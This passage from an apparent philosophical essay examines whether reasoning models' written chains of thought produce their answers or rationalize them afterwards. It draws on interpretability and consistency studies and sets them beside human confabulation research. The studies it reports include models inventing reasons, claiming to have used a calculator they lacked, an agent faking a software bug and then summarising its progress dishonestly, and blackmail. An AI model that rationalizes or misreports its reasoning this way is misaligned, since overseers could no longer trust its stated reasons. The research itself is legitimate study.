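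The loan decisions are harder to classify, because Arcuschin and colleagues looked only at what the models wrote. Claude Sonnet 4's two responses relied on the same debt ratio but gave it opposite weights. The mention of religion could have tilted the model's reasoning, or the model could have been defending a decision it had already made. One could test this by removing the sentence about religion, inserting the paragraph that calls the debt insurmountable, and leaving out the decision. If the model then rejected the application, and hadn't been set on rejecting it before writing the original paragraph, religion would have worked by changing how much the debt seemed to matter.

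## Do models rationalize answers reached another way, and do people?

When researchers plant a cue, they know what an honest account of the answer should mention, but without one they need some other sign that a model's stated reasons did not produce its answer. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) looked for contradictions by asking a model whether X is bigger than Y and, in a separate conversation, whether Y is bigger than X.

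### The same answer to opposite questions

The researchers wrote 4,834 pairs of questions about 29 kinds of fact, such as which of two films came out later. In each pair, the right answer is yes to one question and no to the other. They chose fairly obscure films, people and places to make the questions harder. Each model answered every question ten times, reasoning step by step each time.

One pair of questions compared the Ajay River in India with Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. Asked whether the river is south of the salt flat, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote that India is in the Northern Hemisphere and Argentina in the Southern, and correctly answered no. Asked whether the salt flat is south of the river, it often wrote that "south of" is meaningless for places on different continents, and again answered no. This contradicts its first argument, which used hemispheres to compare the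 same two places. Across 200 attempts at each question, it answered no to the first 99% of the time and to the second 63%.

A pair counts as rationalization if it meets three conditions:

1. The model's accuracy on the two questions differs by at least 50 percentage points.
2. Over all questions of the same kind, its answers lean towards yes or towards no by at least five points from an even split.
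3. The question it does worse on is the one where that lean favours the wrong answer.

The first condition is looser than it may seem. If $a$ is the accuracy on the question whose answer is yes, and $b$ the accuracy on the other, then the number of yes answers in 20 responses is

$$10a + 10(1-b) = 10 + 10(a-b)$$

A gap of 0.5 therefore means that 15 of 20 answers are the same. A model that always gets one question right and guesses on the other would qualify. The other two conditions are meant to exclude isolated mistakes, but a mistake unrelated to the lean would still match the lean's direction about half the time.

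These are some of the results:

| Model | Pairs that met all three conditions | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 13.49% | 12.57–14.47% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 7.42% | 6.68–8.16% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.17% | 1.76–2.60% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, no extended thinking | 1.84% | 1.47–2.23% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.37% | 0.22–0.55% |
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 0.37% | 0.22–0.55% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, up to 64,000 tokens of thinking | 0.25% | 0.12–0.39% |
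| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.14% | 0.06–0.27% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, up to 1,024 tokens of thinking | 0.04% | 0.00–0.10% |

Reasoning models mostly did well, but so did GPT-4o, which isn't one.

### What the low rates leave open

Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the lowest rate, 0.04% (two pairs), partly because it sometimes declined to answer. With the small thinking budget, at least one of its ten responses gave no clear yes or no on 27.1% of the questions, compared with 6.5% with the large budget. Arcuschin and colleagues read the responses and found that with the large budget, the model sometimes invented reasons for a yes or a no where, with the small budget, it had responded that it didn't know.

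Some of the flagged pairs may not involve rationalization. One of the researchers checked 300 pairs that had passed the filter for ambiguous wording and judged 2% ambiguous. That is several times the rate at which the best models' pairs were flagged, so ambiguous questions could account for much of those models' rate. For instance, Claude 3.7 Sonnet said both that Mérida is smaller than Pavlohrad and that Pavlohrad is smaller than Mérida, but sources disagree about Mérida's area by a factor of two. GPT-4o-mini's rate of 13% is far too high for ambiguity to explain.

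The rates could also greatly underestimate how often models rationalize, because the test detects a bias towards one answer only when it leads to a wrong answer. If a model is biased towards yes, and yes is correct, the reasons it writes to defend that answer will look sound. Similarly, a model that reaches the correct answer at once and then writes four paragraphs supporting it will never contradict itself, however little those paragraphs affect its answer. The researchers accept that consistent answers are necessary but not sufficient for faithful reasoning.

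A rival explanation for the contradictions is that the order of the names affects which facts a model recalls, and those facts then produce the answer. The researchers' best example concerns the release date of *Puratchikkaaran*, a Tamil film that Claude 3.7 Sonnet seems to know nothing about. Asked directly for the date with extended thinking on, it gave answers from 1987 to 2013. Asked whether *Taal*, a 1999 film, came out later than *Puratchikkaaran*, it said yes in 25 of 25 attempts. Asked whether *Puratchikkaaran* came out later than *Taal*, it said yes in 23 of 25.

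Random guessing can't produce this. If a fraction $q$ of the model's guesses put the unknown film before 1999, whichever question it gets, it would say yes to the first question with probability $q$ and to the second with probability at most $1-q$. The two rates could then add up to no more than 100%, but they added up to 192%. The date the model wrote must have depended on the question, in a way that made yes the right answer.

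This doesn't mean the reasoning had no effect on the answer. The model wrote a date, compared it correctly with 1999, and answered accordingly. Its lean towards yes may have determined the date, which then determined the answer, just as Ruth's sister could influence her two pages without dictating the verdict. If so, "post-hoc" is a doubtful description of the reasoning, because the answer depended on it.

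Other flagged pairs fit a change in recall less well. Among the eight models with at least 30 flagged pairs, the argument changed but the facts did not in a median of 18% of pairs, and only the facts changed in a further 52%. Gemini 1.5 Pro sometimes changed a general rule, writing that American postal codes rise from west to east for one question and from east to west for its reverse. A language model sorted the pairs into these finer categories, and its labels agreed only moderately with other judgments.

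To see whether the lean was there before the reasoning, the researchers trained probes on Llama 3.3 70B's activations from when it read the prompt. The best probe accounted for 67% of the variation in how often the model says yes to different kinds of question, including kinds absent from the probe's training data. However, they picked that probe from many layers and positions, and it predicts a general lean, such as a tendency to say yes about film dates, not the answer to a particular question.

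In a different sort of case, from mathematics, the answer is right but the written reasons can't support it. One Putnam competition problem asks for which positive integers $n$ the equation $2a^n + 3b^n = 4c^n$ has a solution in positive integers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without extended thinking, tried one set of numbers for $n=2$, which failed. It then claimed a "careful examination of the constraints", which it hadn't written, and concluded that only $n=1$ works. In a fresh conversation, the same model judged the step invalid. One failed attempt isn't enough to single out $n=1$, so the answer must have come partly from a hunch or from memory.

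### Results on newer models

These rates come from models from 2024 and 2025. Developers of many newer models publish only a summary of the reasoning, which makes this kind of comparison harder. Tests with planted cues have also become less useful. According to Mayne, Kang and colleagues, Claude Opus 4 began to ignore such cues reliably, and Anthropic dropped the test for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Their own test asks whether a model's explanation helps an observer to predict what it will do in a similar case. Suppose a model says that a patient probably has no heart disease and gives his age as the reason. An observer would then expect a different verdict for a patient of another age. If observers predict correctly with probability $P_0$ from the answer alone and $P_1$ when they also see the explanation, the gain is

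$$\frac{P_1 - P_0}{1 - P_0}$$

The gain is the share of the observers' errors that explanations remove, so a rise in accuracy from 70% to 79% would be a gain of 0.3. The researchers tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of cases from health, business and ethics, with five other language models as the observers. Every model's explanations helped the observers, removing up to a third of their errors. A model's own explanation helped more than one written by a different model that had given the same answer.

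So the explanations contain information about how the models decide, but they sometimes mislead. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 explained that it would not actively cause harm. When the researchers swapped the genders of the people involved, it chose to actively cause harm, and neither explanation mentioned gender. Claude Opus 4.5 did the same. The test can't show whether the reasons came before the verdict, because an accurate explanation written afterwards would score just as well. But it can detect bias in matters of judgment, where there is no single right answer for the yes/no test to use. Arcuschin and colleagues found similar influences, including an applicant's fluency in Spanish, in their later work on hiring, loans and admissions.

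*DERELAB* (2026) changed the order of two questions. Models read a new piece of information, then said whether a conclusion still held and whether the information weakened it. Some models assessed the information less accurately when they had to do so before judging the conclusion. *DERELAB* takes this to mean that they had partly been fitting their assessment to a verdict they had already given. That is plausible, but judging the conclusion first may also simply help a model assess the information.

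### Working backwards from a suggested answer

Apart from the probes on Llama 3.3 70B, this evidence comes from what models write. Researchers at Anthropic traced the model's internal computation on the trigonometry problem mentioned earlier. They built an attribution graph, a map of which internal features influence which others on a given prompt. A feature is a pattern in the activations that represents something recognisable, such as the number 5.

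The problem required Claude 3.5 Haiku to multiply the cosine of 23,423 by five. The model can't compute that cosine directly. The user said he had worked the problem out by hand and got 4. In the graph, the 4 from the user's remark and the 5 from the coming multiplication both led to 0.8, which is 4 divided by 5. The model then wrote 0.8 as the cosine.

Suppressing the features for 4, for 5 or for the division moved the model away from 0.8. When the researchers changed the suggested answer, the reasoning ended at the new one. On a comparable problem with the square root of 0.64, which the model can compute, it found the root correctly whatever the user suggested. When the user suggested no answer for the cosine, the model claimed to have used a calculator, which it didn't have. In the graph, its answer looked like a guess.

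This is the clearest case of rationalization in a language model, because the answer demonstrably produced the reason. Yet the answer might still depend on the written reasoning. If someone changed the written 0.8 to 0.6, the model might well multiply by five and answer 3. An experimenter who edited only that line would conclude that the reasoning determined the answer, and would miss that the model had derived the 0.8 from the answer.

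The researchers admit that the graph leaves out part of the computation, including whatever made the model attend to the user's answer. They also chose a few prompts where they already suspected the result, so the case shows that backward reasoning happens but not how often.

In *Catching rationalization in the act*, Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026) tried to detect rationalization on a larger scale. They gave three small models, one of them a reasoning model, thousands of multiple-choice questions with and without a hint. They called a response *motivated* if the model switched to the hinted option, *resistant* if it kept its own answer, and *aligned* if it would have chosen the hinted option anyway. They kept only responses where a keyword search found no mention of the hint in the reasoning.

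Before the models wrote anything, probes of their activations could predict which responses would be motivated, with an AUROC between 0.65 and 0.82. When the task was only to tell motivated from aligned responses, these early probes did about as well as GPT-5-nano, a small language model that read the whole chain of thought, and probes at the end of the reasoning did better. So the activations hold information about the hint's influence that GPT-5-nano, and perhaps other readers of the text, would miss.

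They don't necessarily contain a finished answer. A model is easier to sway on a question it is unsure about, so a probe that detected uncertainty would predict switching fairly well. In the comparison with aligned responses, a probe could also succeed by detecting a conflict between the hint and the option the model was inclined to choose. In neither case would the probe's success mean that the model had accepted the hint. Mirtaheri and Belkin say they don't know which features their probes use or whether those features cause the switch.

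They also trained probes to recover the hinted option itself. In one setting with Qwen3-8B, the probes were right 99% of the time at the start of the reasoning, close to chance in the middle, and right 95% of the time near the end. The researchers suggest that the model returns to the hint as it prepares its answer. But the probes could recover the hinted option even when the model had rejected it, so their accuracy near the end does not show that the model is following the hint.

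### Stockings, faces and button presses

Psychologists have observed similar rationalization in people. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson describe asking 52 shoppers which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best. Shoppers chose the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost. Nobody gave position as a reason, and when the experimenters asked whether it could have mattered, nearly everyone denied it.

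In another of their experiments, students memorised pairs of words such as "ocean" and "moon" and later had to name a detergent. Memorising related words like these raised the rate of the expected answers, such as "Tide", from about 10% to 20%. The students hardly ever mentioned the words when explaining their answers. They said that Tide is the best-known detergent, or that their mothers used it. Psychologists call this confabulation, which means sincerely giving an explanation that isn't based on knowledge of the real causes.

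We should read these numbers as carefully as those for planted hints. If 10% would have said "Tide" anyway, about half of those who said it did so without help from the words, and their explanations may have been correct. We also don't know how position affected the shoppers. Perhaps they looked from left to right and each pair felt a little better than the one before, in which case "it feels finer" was a true report of how the last pair felt to them.

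Nisbett and Wilson argued that people explain their choices by guessing what would plausibly cause them. They found that outsiders who only read about an experiment named much the same causes as the participants did. Language models did better on the nearest comparable test, in which Mayne and colleagues found that a model's own explanations helped observers predict its other decisions more than another model's explanations did. But predicting other decisions is easier than naming the cause of one.

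In 2005, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues had people explain choices they had never made. They showed 120 participants pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face was more attractive. On three of the 15 trials, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the rejected photograph and asked the participant to explain the choice. Participants noticed the switch at the time in only about 13% of these trials. Including switches they claimed afterwards to have noticed raised the total to no more than 26%. One man said he had chosen the woman in the photograph because he liked earrings, although the woman he had actually chosen wore none.

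The effect, which they named choice blindness, has also appeared in choices that don't involve faces. In a 2010 study in a supermarket, shoppers noticed at most a third of the swaps between two jams or two teas, and no more than half even when the flavours were as different as cinnamon-apple and grapefruit. In a 2012 survey on moral questions, the researchers secretly reversed two of the statements that people had rated. They found that 69% of participants accepted at least one reversal, and 53% argued clearly for the opposite of a view they had just stated.

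In a third kind of experiment, researchers look for a person's choice in brain activity before the person reports it, as they do with a probe in a model. Chun Siong Soon and colleagues (2008) had 14 people lie in a brain scanner and press a left or right button whenever they felt like it. A classifier could predict which button they would press from activity up to seven seconds before they said they had decided. Its accuracy was only about 60%, where guessing gives 50%, though newspapers reported that the brain decides before we do.

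An accuracy of 60% is consistent with a slight lean that the person could easily have gone against. It may not even reflect a lean towards the coming choice. People asked to choose at random tend to avoid long runs of the same button, and Martin Lages and Katarzyna Jaworska showed in 2012 that a classifier given only a person's earlier responses could do about as well. The task also gave people no reason to prefer either button, so it can't show that reasons have no effect when people do have them. The near-perfect readings that Cox and colleagues got from models on anachronisms are much stronger evidence of an early answer.

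### What a confabulator can still know

Suppose a psychologist discovers that Ruth trusts Daniel because he looks like her late brother, though Ruth had said it was because of the loan and the secret. Agentialists can concede that she was wrong about this and still defend her authority by separating three questions: whether she trusts Daniel, what reasons she sees for trusting him, and what led her to trust him. The last is about the history of her mind, and a psychologist may answer it better than she can. Ruth answers the first two by thinking about Daniel, and the psychologist's discovery doesn't entitle anyone else to answer them for her.

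This reply works well for the stockings. A shopper who says the right-hand pair is the best because it is sheerer does believe it's the best, and does count its sheerness in its favour. She is mistaken about the stockings and about what caused her belief, but her mistake about the cause doesn't show that she is wrong about what she believes.

Choice blindness is harder to deal with, because the man with the photograph seems to be wrong about his own preference. An agentialist may say that he has made up his mind again and now prefers the face in his hand. Some evidence supports this. In a 2018 study of 140 people, Thomas Strandberg and colleagues secretly reversed answers to political questions. Participants who accepted the reversals moved towards the reversed position, and the change lasted at least a week. It was considerably larger among those who had also been asked to argue for the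 reversed position. Giving reasons had helped to form the attitude, which is roughly what agentialists think reasons do. But the reasons supported an answer that the experimenters had secretly switched, which is a problem for the agentialist view.

Agentialists who follow Burge, at least, can't treat such results as irrelevant. As Gertler explains, Burge holds that we are entitled to judgments about our own attitudes only if those judgments are reliable in normal circumstances and permissible for a rational agent. A few errors produced by sleight of hand don't threaten that entitlement, but we would lose it if people ordinarily misjudged what they believe.

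Peter Carruthers thinks the problem is general. In *The Opacity of Mind* (2011), he argues that we learn what we believe and intend by interpreting ourselves, much as we interpret other people, without noticing that we are doing it. On this view, confabulation is mistaken self-interpretation, and it feels no different from the accurate kind. Johansson and Hall's results fit this. They compared people's explanations for swapped photographs with their explanations for the ones they had really chosen, and found no difference in how certain, specific or emotional they were. That is consistent with people making up reasons in both cases, but we'd also expect it if a false explanation can simply sound like a true one.

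Krista Lawlor raised a more specific objection to Moran in *Elusive Reasons* (2003). She drew on studies in which Wilson and his colleagues asked people to list their reasons for an attitude, such as their feelings about the person they were dating, before rating it. These people's ratings predicted their later behaviour less well than the ratings of people who hadn't analysed their reasons. They had deliberated and sincerely avowed the result, as Moran recommends, but the avowal didn't match the attitude that governed their behaviour, so they were wrong about more than its causes.

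Lisa Bortolotti takes a milder view in *Stranger than Fiction* (2018). She agrees with agentialists that people who confabulate needn't be wrong about what they prefer. But they get the explanation wrong, and one poorly grounded claim tends to lead to others. The shopper, for example, may conclude she is good at judging fabric. Still, people usually have no access to the real cause, so the realistic alternative to confabulating is to say nothing. Bortolotti thinks offering an explanation helps people see themselves as competent and largely coherent agents. A true explanation would help less, because "it was on the right" makes the choice look foolish.

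The agentialist reply is sound, but it establishes less than agentialists might hope. Ruth may sincerely regard Daniel's repayment of the loan as a reason to trust him even when her trust doesn't depend on it. If she learned that he had never repaid the money, and went on trusting him as before for some new reason, she would still be the authority on what she believes, but she would not have been holding the belief for the reason she first gave.

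### Where the comparison with people fails

In the human experiments, people mostly give their reasons after choosing. The shopper explains her choice of stockings only after making it, so her explanation can't have produced the choice. A reasoning model writes its reasons before it answers, so they may have helped produce the answer. Confabulation in people is therefore poor evidence that a chain of thought has no effect on the answer. Wilson's studies of people who listed their reasons first are a better comparison, and in those studies listing reasons changed what people said they felt.

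One of the hints used by Mirtaheri and Belkin closely resembles choice blindness. The prompt contains an answer that appears to be the model's own, and the user asks the model to explain its reasoning. This hint produced the most switches of the three kinds they tested. However, the man in the choice-blindness experiment had seen the other face seconds earlier and could have remembered it. The model's only record of what it said is the conversation, and that record is forged, so it can detect the swap only if the answer looks implausible.

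Experimenters also have far more control over a model than over a person. Nisbett and Wilson couldn't send a shopper back to the moment before her choice and rearrange the stockings. They had to compare groups, so they couldn't tell which shoppers had been influenced by position. With a model, a researcher can restore the same text and activations, change one thing, and run it 200 times. This is how we know that the 0.8 came from the user's 4. No study of human confabulation has traced a stated reason to its source this way.

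But people can be held to the reasons they give. If Ruth tells her neighbour that she trusts Daniel because he repaid the loan, the neighbour can bring it up a month later, and Ruth will have to stand by the reason or explain why she dropped it. Strandberg's participants kept some of their new opinions for a week. A person who gave both of Gemini's arguments about the salt flat in one afternoon would be embarrassed by the inconsistency. Gemini wrote them in separate conversations and had no access to either one while writing the other, so only its training could keep them consistent.

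Within one conversation the difference is smaller, since a user can quote the model's first argument back to it and ask how it fits with the second. Between conversations, someone else has to hold the model to its earlier argument. The observers in Mayne and colleagues' study do this when they accept a model's stated reasons and use them to predict what it will do next. GPT-5.2's refusal to actively cause harm led them to a clear prediction for the dilemma with the genders swapped, but the prediction was wrong.

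## Can a model whose answer is fixed early still have made up its mind?

The experiments on early answers and rationalization suggest a sceptical argument about reasoning models:

1. A verdict is an agent's own only if the agent's deliberation settled it.
2. The only deliberation a reasoning model does is the reasoning it writes.
3. In many cases, the written reasoning did not settle the verdict.
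4. So in those cases the verdict isn't the model's own, and the text merely narrates it.

The claim that written reasoning often settles nothing is the easiest to test, and how true it is depends on the task. When Qwen3-4B chose a tool from a list, the answer it gave without reasoning almost never changed, but on mathematics problems its answer changed at least once in about four out of five traces.

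"Settle" is also ambiguous. If it means that the reasoning produces the answer, the reasoning didn't settle most of the tool choices. If it means only that the reasoning can overturn the answer, we learn little from an answer that stayed the same, because different reasoning might have changed it. On Cox and colleagues' anachronism questions, for instance, misleading edits to the reasoning changed more than half of the answers the models seemed to have from the start.

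### Answers held from the start

The sceptic's opening premise is false on the standing reading, which concerns how a verdict responds to reasons, not how it came about. Gertler's account of passive states offers some support for this reading. A taste for pistachio ice cream is passive because nobody can argue a person out of it, even if she deliberately cultivated it. This doesn't refute the process reading, on which deliberation is necessary but may not be enough. But it suggests that an attitude is active because of its present sensitivity to reasons, not its history.

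An easy answer could therefore be a model's own even though the model had it before writing a word. To find out, an experimenter would have to give the model reasons against its answer. Suppose a model favours the Python 2 answer to a question about Python 3. In some runs, the experimenter inserts a good reason to reconsider, that `print` needs brackets in Python 3. In others, she inserts an equally long and confident remark that the other options are shorter. Here are three invented results:

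| Model | Drops its answer after the good reason | Drops its answer after the bad reason |
|---|---|---|
| Stubborn | 5% | 5% |
| Pliable | 90% | 85% |
| Reasonable | 80% | 10% |

Only the reasonable model satisfies the standing reading. The stubborn model's answer, like the taste for pistachio, doesn't respond to reasons. The pliable model revises its answer readily, but the quality of the reason matters little, since the bad reason changes the answer almost as often as the good one.

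Real models often seem easy to sway. Agolli (2026), in *Can an AI Agent Be Epistemically Akratic?*, reviews studies of how models respond to challenges. Models abandoned correct answers when users questioned them, and when they reviewed their own answers without outside feedback, they made more right answers wrong than they corrected. Dharshan Kumaran and colleagues found that Gemma 3 12B gave way easily to contrary advice when its confidence was below a certain threshold, and became abruptly resistant above it. A sensible reasoner should also be harder to sway when she is more confident, so the test for the standing reading is whether a model above the threshold still accepts good advice while rejecting bad advice.

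The same distinction separates checking an answer from defending it. Suppose a model's early answers are right on 80 questions and wrong on 20. If the model uses its reasoning to check them, it might overturn 15 of the wrong answers and one of the right ones. If it uses its reasoning to defend them, it might overturn one of each. Most answers stay the same in both cases, but checking overturns 75% of the wrong ones and defending only 5%.

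On *Humanity's Last Exam*, at least a third of Qwen3-4B's answers were wrong from the start and never changed. The model may have been defending those answers, but it may also not have known enough to find its mistakes. A fairer test would present the same answer in a fresh conversation as somebody else's work. If the model finds the mistake there but still argues for the answer when the work is its own, it is defending the answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came close to this when it judged its own step in the Putnam problem invalid in a fresh conversation. Ri and colleagues' study of refusals also offers evidence that reasoning wasn't checking the answer, since it made models more or less compliant overall without helping them tell harmful requests from harmless ones.

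### Reasoning that the model doesn't write down

The sceptic also assumes that a model deliberates only in writing. Wang thinks that most reasoning happens in the activations and that the text is only a partial interface to it. He cites systems that reason in continuous activations instead of words and can outperform written chains of thought on tasks that require backtracking. These systems show that unwritten reasoning is possible, though ordinary reasoning models don't work that way. Wang would give up his view if experiments that held computation equal repeatedly showed that editing the text changed answers more than matched edits to the activations did. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane found that text edits had the larger effect, but they changed the activations at only one layer, so the edits weren't matched.

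Researchers at Anthropic have looked for unwritten steps directly. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, published in July 2026, they searched Claude models for activations that the models could put into words. Their method, the Jacobian lens, assigns each word in the vocabulary a direction in the activations that makes the model more likely to write that word, now or later. It uses the matrix

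$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

Here $h_{\ell,t}$ is the activations at layer $\ell$ and token $t$. The derivative measures how a small change in them affects the last layer at the same token or a later one, $t'$. Averaging over a thousand prompts picks out what the model is generally in a position to output, rather than what it is producing on one prompt.

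When a Claude model read "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, though the word appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. The researchers swapped the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant", and the answer changed from 8 to 6. On 50 two-step questions like this, such swaps produced the matching answer 54% of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Swapping the middle step typically took effect at an earlier layer than swapping the answer did, which suggests that the swaps didn't work just because the direction for "spider" included a bit of "8".

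These answers depend on an unwritten step and on its content, so they pass the dependence and content tests inside the activations. A model could work out an answer this way before it writes anything, and a probe at the end of the prompt would then detect the result of that reasoning. The reasoning would have to fit within the layers of a forward pass. The longest chain the researchers describe in detail is the calculation (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, for which 21, 42 and 49 became prominent in that order as Opus 4.5 processed the prompt.

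This kind of unwritten reasoning seems to contribute little where the written reasoning contributes least. The researchers removed the ten most active of these directions at each token over a range of layers, except those for words the model was about to write. With the widest range, Sonnet 4.5 failed nearly all the two-step questions, but its score hardly changed on MMLU, where DeepSeek-R1's answers formed so early. The MMLU answers therefore look more like recall than hidden deliberation. However, the comparison is between different models, and recall isn't always so robust. The same removal did serious damage on TriviaQA, where models must produce a fact instead of choosing it from a list.

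### Which steps count as reasons?

An agentialist will object that a step in a computation isn't by itself a reason. A pocket calculator doing the same sum also passes through 21 and 42, but it doesn't take 42 as a reason for 49. Burge's critical reasoner, by contrast, can assess her reasons and drop the bad ones.

One of the experiments makes this objection more concrete. The researchers showed Sonnet 4.5 a passage in Spanish and swapped the direction for "Spanish" with the one for "French". When asked for a famous author in the passage's language, the model named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. When asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. Both responses depended on the passage's language, but the model drew on that fact in the form it uses for reports only when it named an author. The passage's language caused the Spanish continuation, but it was probably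 not a reason the model had for writing it.

A consideration that a model can report may also influence its behaviour, though reporting it and being influenced by it aren't the same. The researchers trained Haiku 4.5 to state ethical principles when someone interrupted a task and asked it to reflect. They then tested it without interruptions on transcripts in which an agent had faked a software bug and had to summarise its progress. The training lowered the model's average dishonesty score from 0.25 to 0.07. Removing the directions for 176 words connected with ethics and reflection raised the score to 0.22, while the same removal left the untrained model at 0.25. In a second test, with instructions to deceive users, removing such directions undid only part of the improvement.

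So the considerations that the model had learned to cite when asked also changed what it did when nobody asked. This is close to Hieronymi's requirement that a believer be able to answer when asked why. It doesn't show that the model judged honesty to be a good reason, or that it could have judged otherwise. An active direction for "honest" might prompt behavior the way a reminder stuck to a screen does, without any such judgment. Some unwritten reasoning goes beyond the calculator's, but these experiments don't establish that this is critical reasoning in Burge's sense.

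### Can a predictable choice still be open?

Ruth's sister may be certain that Ruth will trust Daniel once she has thought about the loan and the secret, but Ruth still has to think about them. In *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, Keshet (2026), otherwise a severe critic of claims about machine agency, agrees that a predictable action can be free in the sense relevant to responsibility. That freedom depends on responding to reasons and on the action being the agent's own.

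A question can still be open for a model even when its answer is predictable. If the software always picks the most probable token, the prompt in principle fixes everything the model will write, including its answer. If that closed the question, no model could deliberate at this setting, and adding randomness would hardly help. Similarly, the product of 347 and 86 is fixed before a schoolgirl works it out, and her teacher may know that it is 29,842, but she doesn't have the answer until she has done the working. When Ruth's chance of trusting Daniel is 99% before she writes, whether the question is still open for her depends on whether that figure describes her current view or an observer's prediction of where her writing will lead.

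So the reasoning can still settle an answer that a probe decodes early, if the probe picks up features of the question that will lead the reasoning to that answer. In that case, removing the reasoning should often change the answer. If the answer stays the same without the reasoning, the model probably had it already, though the interruption itself may have prompted it. If the model also keeps its answer when given good reasons against it, the question was closed in the stronger sense that matters to the standing reading. Most answers to the anachronism questions stayed the same without the reasoning, so most of those questions were not open when the models began to write. But the effect of the misleading edits shows that the answers were far from immovable.

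### Can a model commit itself to anything?

All three replies assume that a model could make up its mind, which Keshet denies. He argues that only an agent that makes commitments can be morally responsible. To make commitments, an agent must have thoughts that mean something to the agent itself and be able to take its actions as its own. A thermometer that shows 22°C has no such thoughts. Its reading is about the temperature only because people interpret it that way, and when the reading is wrong, the thermometer has malfunctioned but hasn't made a mistake. Keshet thinks language models are in the same position. A reasoning model may generate several solutions and choose the most frequent one, but on his view it never evaluates "reasons as reasons".

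Keshet's conclusion concerns moral responsibility, but his premises would also rule out avowals, since an avowal is a commitment. Those premises don't depend on when an answer forms. Even if every chain of thought had settled a question that was still open when it began, Keshet would say that the model had committed itself to nothing. His argument is independent of the sceptic's, so evidence for one does little to support the other.

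Part of Keshet's case rests on a description of training that fits reasoning models badly. He writes that models learn to predict the next token of human text, that sampling isn't used during training, and that the objective encodes statistical regularities, not truth conditions. But DeepSeek-R1-Zero learned from its own sampled outputs, with a reward for correct answers. Keshet also claims that statistical correlations, rather than reasons, control models' behaviour. The experiments are more mixed. Objections that a model wrote into its own reasoning sometimes eliminated blackmail, but many biasing cues changed answers even though they weren't good reasons to.

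But these corrections don't address his main point. Rewarding a model for correct answers doesn't make those answers mean anything to it, and a verdict could respond to reasons without the model owning it. Here he relies largely on the lack of evidence that models attribute actions to themselves, but there is now a little evidence of something similar. According to Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), when Claude plays another character, the directions for "fictional" and "disclaimer" become active at the start of each turn, as if to mark the words as not its own. Keshet could reply that such a marker has no more meaning for the model than 22°C has for the thermometer. His view is hard to test because he names no finding that would count against it, but that doesn't make it false.

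If he is right, no model has ever literally made up its mind. But it would matter to readers whether a model's verdict depended on the reasons written above it, and the three tests would still measure that.

### When the same question gets different verdicts

Keshet's example of a missing commitment is a model that in one context generates the claim that people ought to keep promises, in another generates a justification for breaking them, and cannot reconcile the two. This inconsistency counts against the model only if the same agent made both statements.

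Suppose a model answers a question 100 times, choosing B in 60 runs and C in 40. Keshet is right that a random draw isn't a choice, but it matters when the draw changes the answer. An early draw may lead the model to write about a different consideration and so reach a different answer. Similarly, Ruth might remember the hospital on one afternoon but not on another, and decide based on what she remembers. If the runs differ only at the final letter, the model is like Ruth writing her two pages and then tossing a coin.

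An experimenter can separate these cases by comparing complete new runs with runs that keep the reasoning and redraw only the answer. Let $X$ be 1 for B and 0 for C, and let $R$ be the reasoning text. The variance of the answers splits into two parts:

$$\mathrm{Var}(X) = \mathrm{Var}\big(\mathbb{E}[X \mid R]\big) + \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}(X \mid R)\big]$$

The first part of the variance comes from differences between texts, and the second from the final draw. If 60% of answers are B, the total variance is 0.24. If every text makes one of the two answers 95% likely, the final draw contributes only 0.0475, and differences between texts account for about 80% of the total. If every text leaves B at 60%, the reasoning contributed nothing to the differences in answers. The experimenter would first have to delete any sentence that states the answer, as in Garcia's tests.

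A split like this also makes it unclear whose verdict it is. *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (2026) lists several things a model's "I" could refer to, including a single running instance and the model's weights, which are the numbers set by training and shared by every run. *Palatable Conceptions of Disembodied Being* (2025) points out that instances serving different users cannot access one another's memories. A third candidate is the character the model plays, such as Claude. *This Is So Claude!* (2026) describes a proposal by Beckmann and Butlin that the candidate mind is a persona, either within one run or across many runs of the same model. They regard the evidence as preliminary.

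The weights are a poor candidate for the deliberator because they make many courses of reasoning possible, and when answers split 60–40 across runs, the weights have no single verdict. A single run fits the process reading best, because the deliberation happens in that run. If each run is a separate deliberator, two runs that disagree are no more inconsistent than two jurors who vote differently.

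If having made up your mind means holding a lasting view, the character fits that description better, at least for verdicts that should outlast a conversation. Someone who asks what Claude thinks expects much the same answer tomorrow, and a character that says B in 60 runs and C in 40 has no settled view, however well each run reasons. But the character isn't there from the start. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports that before the training that turns a model into an assistant, its reportable activations don't seem to favour any one point of view. Unwritten reasoning can therefore occur without an established character to attribute it to.

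### When the reasoning and the verdict disagree

A model's answer can also contradict its reasoning within a single run. One model wrote that the door was closer to the camera, then answered that the refrigerator was. This may seem like the case of Burge's juror. Philosophers call the juror's condition epistemic akrasia, which means believing something while also believing that one's evidence doesn't justify it.

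Agolli argues that contradictory outputs aren't enough for akrasia. To count as a belief, a conclusion must serve as a premise in the agent's further reasoning and guide what it does. The judgment against it must also have effects, for instance on how the agent qualifies its report or whether it asks for verification. The refrigerator response gives no evidence of either, so the safer claim is that the reasoning failed to control the answer.

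In Agolli's example, an agent correctly infers that some software has a security flaw. A reliable evaluator warns, mistakenly in this case, that investigations like this one usually go wrong. The part of the agent that assesses its own reasoning accepts the warning, but the agent keeps its conclusion. Deferring to that self-assessment would be a mistake here, even though it seems like the obvious thing to do.

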